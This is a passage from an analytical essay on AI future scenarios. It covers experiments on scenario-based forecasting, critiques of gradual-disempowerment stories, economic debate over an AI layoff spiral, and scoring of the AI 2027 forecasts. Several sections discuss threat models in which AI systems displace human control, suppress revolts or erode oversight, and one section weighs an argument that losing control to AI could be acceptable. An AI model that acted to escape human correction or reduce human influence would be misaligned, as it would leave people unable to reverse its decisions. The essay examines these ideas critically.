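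The students seem to have ignored one scenario in each pair. They believed the optimistic story if demand had been high in the last week, and the pessimistic one if it had been low. This made them read even more into a movement that was pure chance. The scenarios didn't cure their overconfidence either. The researchers calculated how much variation in demand each answer implied, and it was too low in all but 6 of the 408 answers.

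The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage, because no story can help people predict random noise, and real scenarios usually contain some information. But the mechanism is plausible outside the laboratory. Someone who has just read about layoffs at a bank, and is then given one story of decline and one of abundance, may well think the layoffs prove which story is true.

Seeing opposite scenarios can also distort people's judgement of each one. In the two experiments of *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), people forecast demand for products and the level of a stock market index, assuming a given scenario came true. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them. This is a distortion because describing the best case doesn't change what would happen in the worst case. Pairing a bleak story with a hopeful one may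 therefore make readers expect worse outcomes from the bleak one.

Scenario writers also commonly ask for "plausible" futures, believing that this frees people from thinking only about what is probable. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues tested this in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), using exercises on coronavirus and the British housing market. They asked one group of participants for extreme values that were still plausible, another for extreme values that were still probable, and a third for surprising values. The first two groups gave similar answers and apparently took "plausible" and "probable" to mean much the same. Only the third group gave more extreme values. Readers may therefore take "plausible" as a claim about probability. The experiment doesn't show that the surprising values were more accurate.

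### Choosing instead of predicting

Scenarios look better in experiments where people have to make a choice. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a manager might support a plan that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" but reject one that "loses 400 of 600". Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves and may have rated it too highly because of the effort they had put in.

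The most realistic evidence comes from American transport planning. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran three one-day workshops at which transport executives, officials and other specialists advised public agencies on what to build over the next 30 years. Each workshop used three or four scenarios, and the researchers randomly assigned each expert to one, keeping the mix of people similar across scenarios. The experts gave their opinions on the investments beforehand. At the workshop, they read their scenario, watched a video about it, discussed it, and voted on which investments would be useful in that future. They then heard about the other scenarios.

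Working through a single scenario changed many judgements, mostly in the direction of the scenario. At a port where experts judged 15 investments, 71 per cent of their judgements had changed by lunchtime. Of the changed judgements, 63 per cent were more favourable when the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, and 69 per cent were less favourable when it had found the investment wasteful. The experts weren't supposed to assume that their scenario would come true when making these judgements.

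This result is worrying because the experts were assigned to groups at random, so an expert's assignment contained no information about the next 30 years. Two equally good experts who agreed about a rail line could come to disagree about it only because they had been given different stories. Prior certainty gave some protection, as only 37 per cent of the judgements that experts had been certain of beforehand changed, but it would protect wrong judgements as well as right ones.

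After the experts had seen all the scenarios, their average confidence was almost the same as at the start of the day (81.4 per cent, against 81.1). Individual confidence had still changed a good deal, with some experts becoming surer and others less sure. So the workshop did not generally reduce overconfidence.

Working through scenarios may also have encouraged caution by making people favour flexible plans. At a third workshop, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports. The least flexible option was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside and choose projects later. After the experts had seen several scenarios, support for specific projects fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 per cent. Phadnis and colleagues had no control group, so a day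 of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. But the change makes sense, because people who take four different futures seriously can see the value of being able to change their plans, even if they don't know which future is most likely.

### What accounts for the difference

Using several stories doesn't guarantee better judgement. Tetlock's experts used several and ended up with impossible probabilities, and Goodwin's students judged worse with two stories than with none. The benefit of using several is narrower. In the transport workshops, people favoured options that suited the single scenario they had seen, and they kept more options open after seeing the rest.

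Writing a scenario might also help judgement more than reading one, because a writer has to choose what happens at each step and so considers alternatives that the finished story leaves out. That would be a good reason to prefer Kokotajlo's afternoon of writing to an afternoon of reading *AI 2027*. But Carroll's students pictured the election for themselves and still came to think the outcome they had pictured was more likely. None of these experiments compared people who read a finished scenario with people who wrote their own on the same subject, so the advantage of writing remains a conjecture.

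The effect of a scenario depends most on the kind of question people answer afterwards. In Istanbul and in Tetlock's exercises, people asked for probabilities after a story gave inflated or inconsistent numbers, while transport experts asked to choose among investments made more flexible choices. Part of this contrast comes from how researchers judge the answers. A set of probabilities can be shown to be wrong, but nobody will know for decades whether the transport experts chose well. A choice is also no safer than a probability if it depends on a forecast. Goodwin's students also had to decide how many units of each product to make, and those with scenarios decided worse because their forecasts were worse.

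People can probably learn to avoid some of these mistakes. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes training for participants in a large forecasting tournament, which took less than an hour a year and covered either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario course taught people to examine their assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and make the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 100 per cent, which Tetlock's experts had failed to do. Collins says there is little evidence that teaching people about their biases helps, and calls this training a rare exception. However, the tournament's questions were resolved soon enough for forecasters to learn from the answers, which isn't true of questions about the end of human influence.

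This evidence comes from only a few studies, mostly of students. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, cite a count of 23 ways of making scenarios, few of which anyone has tested. Some management scholars object to such tests in principle, because a laboratory removes the complexity that scenarios are meant to deal with. That is a fair criticism of Goodwin's random numbers. But without experiments, defenders of scenarios have mainly correlations and anecdotes such as Shell's. Phadnis and colleagues mention a field study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and made more money, but point out that successful companies may be more likely to adopt it.

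### Reading one story of decline

One small pilot did use a scenario about AI. It randomly divided 42 members of an online community that follows AI closely into two groups. One group first imagined being US president while China prepared to hand control of its military to a rapidly self-improving AI system, and decided whether to order an immediate strike. About eight of them (38 per cent) chose to strike. Both groups then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China over the next century.

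| Event in the next 100 years | No scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a joint, monitored project | 13% | 20% |

A combined test of the four questions gave a p-value of 0.04, so a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 25 if the scenario had no effect. With so few participants, that is weak evidence, and because the same people answered all four questions, their answers aren't four separate confirmations. The comparison group read nothing, so we can't tell whether the crisis, the decision about the strike, or just thinking about the two countries for longer made the difference. The estimates that rose were for cooperation,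 which the scenario didn't describe, so the result isn't simply people finding an event more likely after imagining it. The scenario was also about a sudden crisis, so we can learn almost nothing from the result about stories of slow decline.

The older experiments are a better guide for someone about to read such a story, and they suggest writing down a probability first. Suppose a reader gives a 5 per cent chance that most people in today's rich democracies will have lost any real influence over their governments by 2060. After reading about the state funded by AI profits, she wants to raise it to 15 per cent. If she had never considered that a government might stop depending on its citizens' taxes, she has learned something and should probably raise her estimate. If she was moved by the scene in Citrini's memo where protesters blockade an AI company's offices, she should reverse most of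 the increase.

Asking for counts instead of percentages can help too. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25 per cent of students did so. Our reader could likewise picture 100 ways the next few decades might go and ask in how many of them people lose their influence, then in how many they lose it through the tax system. The second group is part of the first, so its number can't be higher. She should also count the futures in which nothing of the kind happens, which she may overlook because she hasn't read a vivid story about them.

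Her estimate for the tax route may be too high, and her estimate for the general outcome may still be too low. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by scenarios favour an outcome reached by one chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. A story about taxation does little to bring the other routes to mind.

The transport workshops suggest that a reader deciding what to support will lean towards whatever would help in the story she happened to read. If she knows only Citrini's memo, she will probably favour payments to households, whereas if she knows only Europe 2031, she will probably favour building data centres. Reading both won't tell her which future is more likely, but it will make it easier to notice when a measure helps in only one of them.

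## What do the gradual stories leave out?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual stories share a large error, which reading several of them won't correct. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he objects that in both Kasirzadeh's perfect storm and the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

### Loops that only reinforce

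Both accounts rely on feedback loops, and according to Jedlička all of them make things worse. He finds no balancing loops, such as voters restricting AI after mass layoffs. He attributes their absence to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. In the weaker version, society has some influence, but technology remains the main driver. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's comparison, in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

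The charge that these stories leave out opposition is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh describes rioters, Citrini's analysts describe protesters outside AI companies, and Critch describes strict regulators. Kulveit and colleagues spend a section on whether the economy, the state and culture could keep one another in check. But in nearly all these cases the opposition arrives late, fails or makes matters worse. A fairer complaint is that the writers assume opposition will lose.

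Jedlička also says the accounts are unlikely to come true exactly as written, but that is true of any detailed story. It matters more whether the things he would add could change the ending.

### Five additions

Jedlička starts with how people interpret events, because they react to what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused them. A company that had lost money through bad decisions could set off a national campaign against AI just by telling the press that chatbots would replace its staff. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI itself, possibly before any such system exists.

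But expectations can also speed the process up. Kulveit and colleagues call one such case anticipatory disinvestment. If students expect AI to translate everything within five years, few will train as translators, and employers will then have to use AI because they can't find human translators.

Mobilisation comes next. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of something similar in the demands of the Writers Guild of America, which went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI in scripts. He expects displaced professionals to organise better than weavers could. He also expects people whose income depends on AI, including AI companies' employees and suppliers, to mobilise against them. He calls these people "AI-loyalists".

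These examples are good evidence that people will resist, but much weaker evidence that they will succeed. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. His example of Marx is better. People who wanted a revolution used Marx's prediction of class conflict as a programme, people who didn't took it as a warning, and both groups changed the society Marx had been describing.

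Lock-in means that an early choice becomes very hard to reverse. In 1846, the British Parliament passed a law that settled a long dispute over the width of railway tracks. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become standard. An early rule about which official decisions need a human being might last as long as these track standards. Lock-in can make countries' futures diverge, but it gives no particular reason for hope, because a country can lock in its dependence on AI as easily as a right to a human hearing.

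Countries will also move at different speeds. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global, whereas Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to diverge. European welfare states and labour laws might absorb job losses that would cause upheaval elsewhere. The Chinese Communist Party can restrain AI companies if it wants to, though this preserves the party's control more than citizens' influence. A slower country could also learn from a faster one's mistakes.

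Kulveit and colleagues answer that if some countries give up part of the economic benefit of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least power. Europe 2031 is more or less a story about that danger. Differences between countries therefore help in the long run only if the cautious countries can survive the competition.

The last addition comes from psychology. People become attached to machines that respond to them. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. The opposite tendency is reactance, an urge to take back a freedom that seems threatened. An AI carer might inspire devotion in one person and rebellion in another, and Jedlička thinks such differences could divide people into political camps. Forster showed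 both reactions in one family, the contented Vashti and her restless son Kuno.

Jedlička has no measure of how strong these mechanisms are. He accepts that some futures with them would still end in disempowerment, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves because they usually have before. So he makes a good case that the stories describe too few possible futures, but he hasn't shown that the ending they share is improbable.

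### Why resistance might weaken

The best reply to Jedlička in Kulveit and colleagues' own paper is that AI could make revolts easier to put down. Until now, every government facing a revolt has needed soldiers to suppress it. It couldn't treat those soldiers or their families and hometowns too badly, and individual soldiers could refuse to fire. The soldiers sent against the Luddites, for example, could at least in principle have changed sides. Automated forces would remove both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a state break up a protest before it was fully under way.

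If this is right, resistance has its best chance early, while employers and the state still need people. But people may have little to complain about then. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete, and it is hard to persuade workers to resist while their pay is rising. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, adds that employers will probably begin by not filling vacancies, which is harder to notice than dismissals. It is also hard to organise a strike over unfilled vacancies.

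Resistance can also backfire. If voters worried about AI propaganda get the state to police it, they give the state more power over what they read at a time when it may be coming to need them less. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people protect one part of society by relying more on another that is also in danger. They add that people need time to learn to see through a new kind of manipulation, as they did with spam email, and that AI may produce new kinds faster than people can learn.

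These arguments are no better supported by measurement than Jedlička's, and most of them apply only once automation is far advanced. Until then, voters and unions keep most of their present strength. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the public will get angry before it loses its leverage. A scenario writer who took both seriously would have to estimate the year when most voters turn against AI and the year when the police can manage without most of their officers, then explain why the events happen in that order.

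### Does Citrini's spiral have a brake?

Economists made a similar objection to Citrini's claim that layoffs and falling spending would feed each other with "no natural brake". They were more specific than Jedlička about what the brakes would be.

Citadel Securities (2026) named the cost of computing power as one limit on how far AI will replace workers. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and an AI system that does the same work costs $10. If companies replace millions of clerks at once, they bid up the price of chips and electricity, and they will stop if the system's cost reaches $30. The logic is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how quickly the supply of computing power grows, and by Citadel's figures companies are spending about $650 billion on expanding it. Dismissed clerks might also offer to work for $20 an hour. Replacement would then stop when the system's cost reached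 $20, but the clerks would earn much less than before.

The speed of adoption is another brake. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then faster as they get cheaper, then slowly again when the easy uses have run out. Citadel thinks Citrini's analysts confused AI's ability to improve itself with companies' ability to reorganise around it.

The third is demand. If AI makes production cheaper, prices fall and people can afford more, or profits rise and the owners spend, invest or pay tax on them. Citadel points out that national accounts define total output and total spending as equal, so output can't keep rising while spending collapses. This rules out what Citrini's analysts call "ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never circulates, though output and spending could still fall together in a slump.

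Citadel concludes that a lasting slump would require much faster adoption, the replacement of nearly all labour, hardly any new investment, unlimited computing power and no government response. An independent opinion is useful because Citadel trades in the markets that the memo had just disrupted, and its reply carries a notice that it isn't investment research.

Imas, an economist who says he is not a macroeconomist, takes the possibility of a slump more seriously than Citadel does. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, he starts with an island that has 100 workers and 10 owners, each of whom wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and picking, the workers earn nothing and can buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200.

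His numerical example is less extreme. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. Labour initially gets 60 per cent of all income, so people spend an average of 62 cents of each extra dollar (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2), plus a baseline of 38 whatever they earn. Output is the baseline divided by the fraction of each extra dollar that people don't spend, or 38/0.38, which is 100. AI then cuts labour's share to 5 per cent, and average spending falls to 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Lower prices raise the baseline only to 40, because people already have most of what they want, so output drops to 40/0.765, or about 52.

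The result depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices fall. With the baseline at 40, output under the same formula shrinks once labour's share drops below about 57 per cent, well before all labour is replaced. If the baseline rose to 57, labour's share could fall to about 33 per cent before output shrank. If the baseline more than doubled, output would grow even if labour got nothing.

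The example also assumes that nobody invests what the owners save. Imas shows that output can still collapse with investment included, but only if interest rates can't fall far enough to make the extra investment worthwhile. He thinks a shrinking economy is unlikely in practice, because people keep finding new things to want, owners would invest in supplying them, and governments would step in before it happened. But he expects weak demand to slow the growth that AI brings.

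Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, is more dismissive. He says that prices are the natural brake and that people will have work even if AI is better at everything. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can do either 100 hours' worth of human coding or 10 hours' worth of human care. To provide an hour's worth of care, the AI gives up 10 hours' worth of coding, while a person gives up only one. So it makes sense to leave the care to people, who have what economists call a comparative advantage in it. Comparative advantage ensures that people have something useful to do as long as AI's time is scarce, but not that the work pays enough to live on. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall.

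Capital Economics' *On that AI "doom loop"* concedes more to Citrini, accepting that demand could fall if a few technology companies took most of the gains and saved them. It proposes that governments tax the excess profits and spend the money, and cites the pandemic as proof that they can act on that scale. Such a policy is probably the most dependable of the brakes, though it would move a country closer to the AI-funded state that Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

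### When a spiral stops

A loop can reinforce itself and still come to a halt. Suppose each dollar of lost income leads, through lower spending and further layoffs, to k more dollars of lost income. Those k dollars lead to a further k², and so on. If k is below 1, the total loss is 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k). The values in this table are illustrative.

| k | Loss in the first four rounds | Total after ten rounds | Final total |
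|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 | 15.9 | No limit |

Citrini's analysts say there is no brake, which in effect means that k will stay at 1 or above. But several things push k lower. People who lose their jobs can draw on savings and unemployment benefits, so their spending falls by less than their income. Some of what they stop buying would have come from abroad, and lower prices let other people buy more. The memo's main contribution is to argue that k would be higher than in an ordinary recession because companies with weak sales would buy more AI and dismiss more people. Even if that is true, k may still be below 1.

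A reader can't work out k from the story, because a writer could describe the first few rounds in almost the same words whether k is 0.5 or 1.1. In both cases, layoffs reduce spending and lower spending causes layoffs. Formal models don't yet resolve this either. Chen distinguishes an economy where new kinds of work absorb the losses, one where labour's share of income settles at a lower level, and one where it falls towards zero. But the paper's stability condition contradicts the equation it is supposed to be derived from, so we can't use the paper to work out which of these to expect.

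Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a runaway spiral. If better AI replaces another few per cent of workers each year, the economy could recover from each new initial loss while labour's share of income kept falling. Citrini's crash depends on a high k, but the story of the state that lives on AI profits would work even if k were zero.

The checks that economists describe keep money circulating, but they don't determine who decides how it is spent. Albrecht correctly points out that spending on data centres is also demand. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy in which almost all activity is like this. Its accounts would balance and its output would grow, but people would have very little say in what it produced.

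Another, more ordinary possibility is that output per person rises while wages stagnate, as happened in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when the Luddites broke looms. Lichtenberg reports a suggestion that the United States may be in a similar period, called an "Engels' pause". Citadel can truthfully say that earlier technologies eventually made societies richer, but some workers lived their whole lives without seeing the gains.

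### A slower technology

The best-known case for slow change is "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change most of life. They treat inventing a method, developing it into products, and adopting those products as separate stages, because each has its own pace. A model might pass a law exam years before any court changes how it hears cases. Factory owners likewise gained little from electric motors for decades, until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around them.

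Slow adoption is not by itself an objection to gradual disempowerment, because Christiano's story and Drago and Laine's essays don't give dates. But a process that takes fifty years gives courts, unions and voters more time to respond, which strengthens Jedlička's case. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about what organisations do with AI models, so rapid progress in the models since 2025 doesn't refute it.

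Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the gradual stories about who stays in charge. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. They argue that companies will want this supervision because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be good business. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to gradually reduce supervision, because a company that checks everything is slower than one that doesn't.

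Narayanan and Kapoor and the stories of gradual disempowerment could both be right about different kinds of failure. An airline suffers immediately if its automated systems cause a crash, so it has a strong reason to keep people watching them. A tax office whose staff approve whatever the system recommends has lower costs and fewer complaints, and may not find out for years that nobody there understands the rules any more. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation looks sound if most failures are like the crash, but the stories of gradual disempowerment are mostly about failures like the tax office's.

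### Is losing control always bad?

All these objections and most of the stories assume that losing control would be bad. Words such as "disempowerment", "curse" and "vassal" imply this before the reader has considered whether it is true. The dividend in Plan A is part of a happy ending, but much the same payment is part of a warning when it comes from a state that lives on AI profits.

Kulveit and colleagues do this too when they compare people in the worst version of their future to cattle on an industrial farm. But they are more careful about a milder version, in which AI produces most culture but still does so for people. They call that outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself", and worry about it mainly because people would find it harder to change course if the culture became harmful.

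Some people go further and argue that a peaceful loss of human power could be good. The Industrial Revolution reduced the influence of the aristocracy, and few people regret that. Many aristocrats still lived comfortably because the economy was growing, and many other people gained. Humans might likewise live well on their property, as pensioners do, under laws that protected them from more powerful AI systems. If those systems had experiences and interests, their gains should count too, because it would be arbitrary to care only about ours.

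One weakness of the comparison is that the aristocrats lost their power to other people, who could certainly enjoy the benefits, while nobody knows whether an AI system can enjoy anything. If it can't, people might give up their influence and no one would gain. The example of pensioners is also less reassuring than it looks. Pensioners and their children can vote, and most younger people expect to be old one day, so they have a reason to keep the law as it is. Powerful AI systems would have no such reason to protect the property of people they didn't need, unless somebody had managed to give them one.

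Kulveit and colleagues reply that even if people lived as well as they do now, they would have lost the ability to direct resources towards ends of their own choosing. That will persuade readers who value choosing for its own sake. Others may care more about the risk of a mistake. Someone who isn't sure whether a world run by AI would be good has a reason to want people to be able to reverse it. So does someone who cares about the welfare of AI systems, since an arrangement that made those systems miserable would need correcting too. On this view, handing over control is acceptable as long as people can take it back, so a story that ends with everyone comfortable still needs to describe what would happen if people tried to do so.

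## How have the scenarios fared, and can a gradual one be scored?

Few AI scenarios are old enough to check against events. "What 2026 Looks Like" has the longest record. Kokotajlo published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and later led the writing of *AI 2027*. The two best records therefore belong largely to the same forecaster, and both stories are about rapid progress. They are still useful here because each makes claims about technology and about how people would respond to it, and a story of gradual disempowerment is accurate only if both kinds of claim are right.

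### Five years of "What 2026 Looks Like"

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo, who had expected AI companies to earn back their training costs by 2023, when those costs would exceed $100 million. He had also expected the United States to restrict China's supply of chips in 2024. He wrote that by 2025 developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on running them longer before they answered, in groups of AI agents that called on and checked one another. All of this happened in some form, although the chip restrictions came in 2022. Kokotajlo says that he kept asking what the obvious next use of the existing technology was, and that he was lucky with the exact years.

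His mistakes about technology were mostly in the details. New chip factories took longer to build than he expected, and the chip shortage didn't ease in 2024. He thought AI agents would come from training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research instead.

He was much further off about politics. In the story, AI propaganda and censorship spread from 2024 onwards, and by 2026 liberals and conservatives in the West use entirely separate sets of online technology. Kokotajlo accepts that he "basically missed this". One reason he suggests is that technology companies changed their politics. In 2021 many of them openly leaned left and moderated their platforms accordingly. He expected them to use AI to moderate more in this way, which would drive their opponents to build their own platforms. Then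 such moderation went out of fashion and some of the companies switched sides, which he could not have predicted from trends in computing power.

He did better with social effects that followed directly from the product, such as people asking chatbots whether they had feelings. The separate internets were an effect several steps further removed from the technology, and each step depended on what politicians, executives and users decided.

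Kokotajlo's prediction about propaganda is the one that most resembles a story of gradual disempowerment, and he isn't sure that it was wrong. He thinks propaganda's effect could be negligible, or as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from the story's first three years.

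| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

Altogether 54 per cent of the predictions were fully right, or 80 per cent counting partial successes. This is impressive for a story written in 2021, but it is one person's judgement, and a grader who already knows what happened has to decide how to divide the story into predictions. The falling success rate is what we would expect if errors build up from year to year. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that "He got it all right", but immediately qualified this with a list of misses. He isn't a neutral judge either, since he worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*.

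### *AI 2027*, graded by its writers

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives a pace for each numerical prediction. If the scenario has a quantity rising steadily from 10 to 20 over a year, and it actually reaches 16, then about seven months of the predicted progress has happened in twelve months, a pace of 0.6.

Overall, the team estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. The story came out in April 2025, 33 months before the end of 2027. At 65 per cent of its pace, the events it sets at the end of 2027 would take 51 months and happen in mid-2029.

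Revenue matched the story more closely than benchmark scores did. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, had risen only from 72 to 74.5 per cent by the time it reached 85 in the story. Other forecasters also overestimated benchmark scores, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes, and in a survey cited by the AI Futures Project they predicted only about half of the leading companies' combined revenue. AI was earning more than its test scores would have suggested, so test scores may be a poor guide to its effects on the economy.

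The 65 per cent figure depends a good deal on the team's choices. The team averaged the categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and it didn't want them to dominate. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. For the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, progress is 1.04 times the pace predicted by one version of the team's model, but 0.66 times the pace in the graph the team originally published, which contained an error.

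The speed-up that AI gives to software research scored badly because the team now thinks it overestimated the early-2025 speed-up when it wrote the story. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for the story's beginning, so this component scored as if hardly any time had passed. A reply under a review in the newsletter Second Thoughts gives the same explanation for the component's score of 17 per cent.

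People who grade themselves may be too generous, especially with partial successes. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, graded ten of its own forecasts as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial ones. Counting them raises its success rate from 20 to 70 per cent. The AI Futures Project chose a less flattering average than it could have, so a bigger problem than generosity is that its pace figure measures only speed. If AI improved exactly on schedule and people kept control of it without difficulty, the pace would be 1.0 even though the story's warning was wrong. The team also checks whether events are heading somewhere else entirely, but it doesn't put a number on this.

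By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate of the pace to 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. The update dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had fared badly, and the computing figures for late 2025, which had mostly fared well. Its estimate therefore isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one.

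In November the team announced that AI was ahead of *AI 2027*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2.

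The team now expects AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that estimates should move in this direction, but puts the chance of such a system arriving in 2027 below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting.

The team first found events moving a third slower than *AI 2027* predicted, then within a year found them ahead of schedule, partly because it was measuring different things. There is no settled verdict yet, but one will come because the scenario's predictions have dates.

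Its social predictions have done less well. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the largest error was about how much attention the public pays to AI. The survey the team had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although the team thought AI was much more prominent than a year earlier and wondered whether it should have picked a different measure. In the story, the Chinese government also brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and makes acquiring computing power a priority, but the team had seen no sign of this by August.

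Two stories with an author in common are a small sample, and politics wasn't always the weak point, since Kokotajlo foresaw the chip restrictions. But society reacted to AI more slowly than he expected in both stories. If powerful people are slow to use AI for propaganda, the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe will take longer, but resistance will also come later if the public is slow to pay attention.

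### Citrini's first nine months

In Citrini's memo, American unemployment is 10.2 per cent in June 2028. In November 2026 it was 4 per cent, slightly lower than in October (IBTimes UK, *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November*, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

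Employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026 up to October, compared with 9,700 in 2025. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributes part of the improvement to AI itself, because constructing data centres has created work for builders and factory workers. It also quotes economists who call layoffs "historically low".

In the memo, the S&P 500 peaks in October 2026 and then falls by 38 per cent. The index fell by about 2.6 per cent in November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). But on 2 December it was still 8.1 per cent higher than at the start of the year, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026).

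Shares in the chip company Nvidia did far worse, and at the start of December they were about 34 per cent below their October record. The timing fits the memo, but the reported causes are quite different. In the memo, shares fall because people who have lost their jobs stop spending. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) gives reasons for the sell-off in AI shares that include worries about circular financing (AI companies and their suppliers paying for one another's purchases), a leadership crisis at Nvidia and Democratic gains in the midterm elections.

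None of this refutes the memo. In its scenario, most of the damage comes in 2027 and 2028 and early layoffs raise profits, so a strong stock market in 2026 fits well. The lack of layoffs fits less well, because layoffs are supposed to start the process.

Unemployment may also be the wrong figure to watch, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The American labour force shrank by 178,000 people in November and by about a million over the year. Economists pointed to retirement and tighter immigration as possible reasons. But in Critch's production web, most workers also retire, with generous packages, so a country could go through most of that story with unemployment at 4 per cent.

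It is too early to score much of Europe 2031. In its story, the wave of ransomware comes in 2027 and the United States rations computing power by country in 2029. The reason for any restriction will matter as much as the restriction itself. In the story, Europe loses access because it has nothing left to bargain with. If an American company kept a new model out of Europe for a few months because of safety concerns or European law, that would resemble the story but wouldn't confirm it.

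### A bet on the Citrini scenario

Traders on the prediction market Kalshi can bet on whether the memo comes true. The contract pays out on "yes" if at least three of five conditions appear in official or published data before July 2028. Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* lists them:

- unemployment above 10 per cent in any month
- the S&P 500 more than 30 per cent below its level when the contract began
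- home values more than 10 per cent lower than a year earlier in any of six named cities
- labour's share of gross domestic income below 50 per cent in any quarter
- consumer prices lower than a year earlier in any month

This is much easier to judge than the memo. The rules specify that the first published figure for labour's share counts, which matters because statisticians revise their figures. In late 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000, so a bet that employers had added 50,000 jobs would have been won on the earlier figure and lost on the later one.

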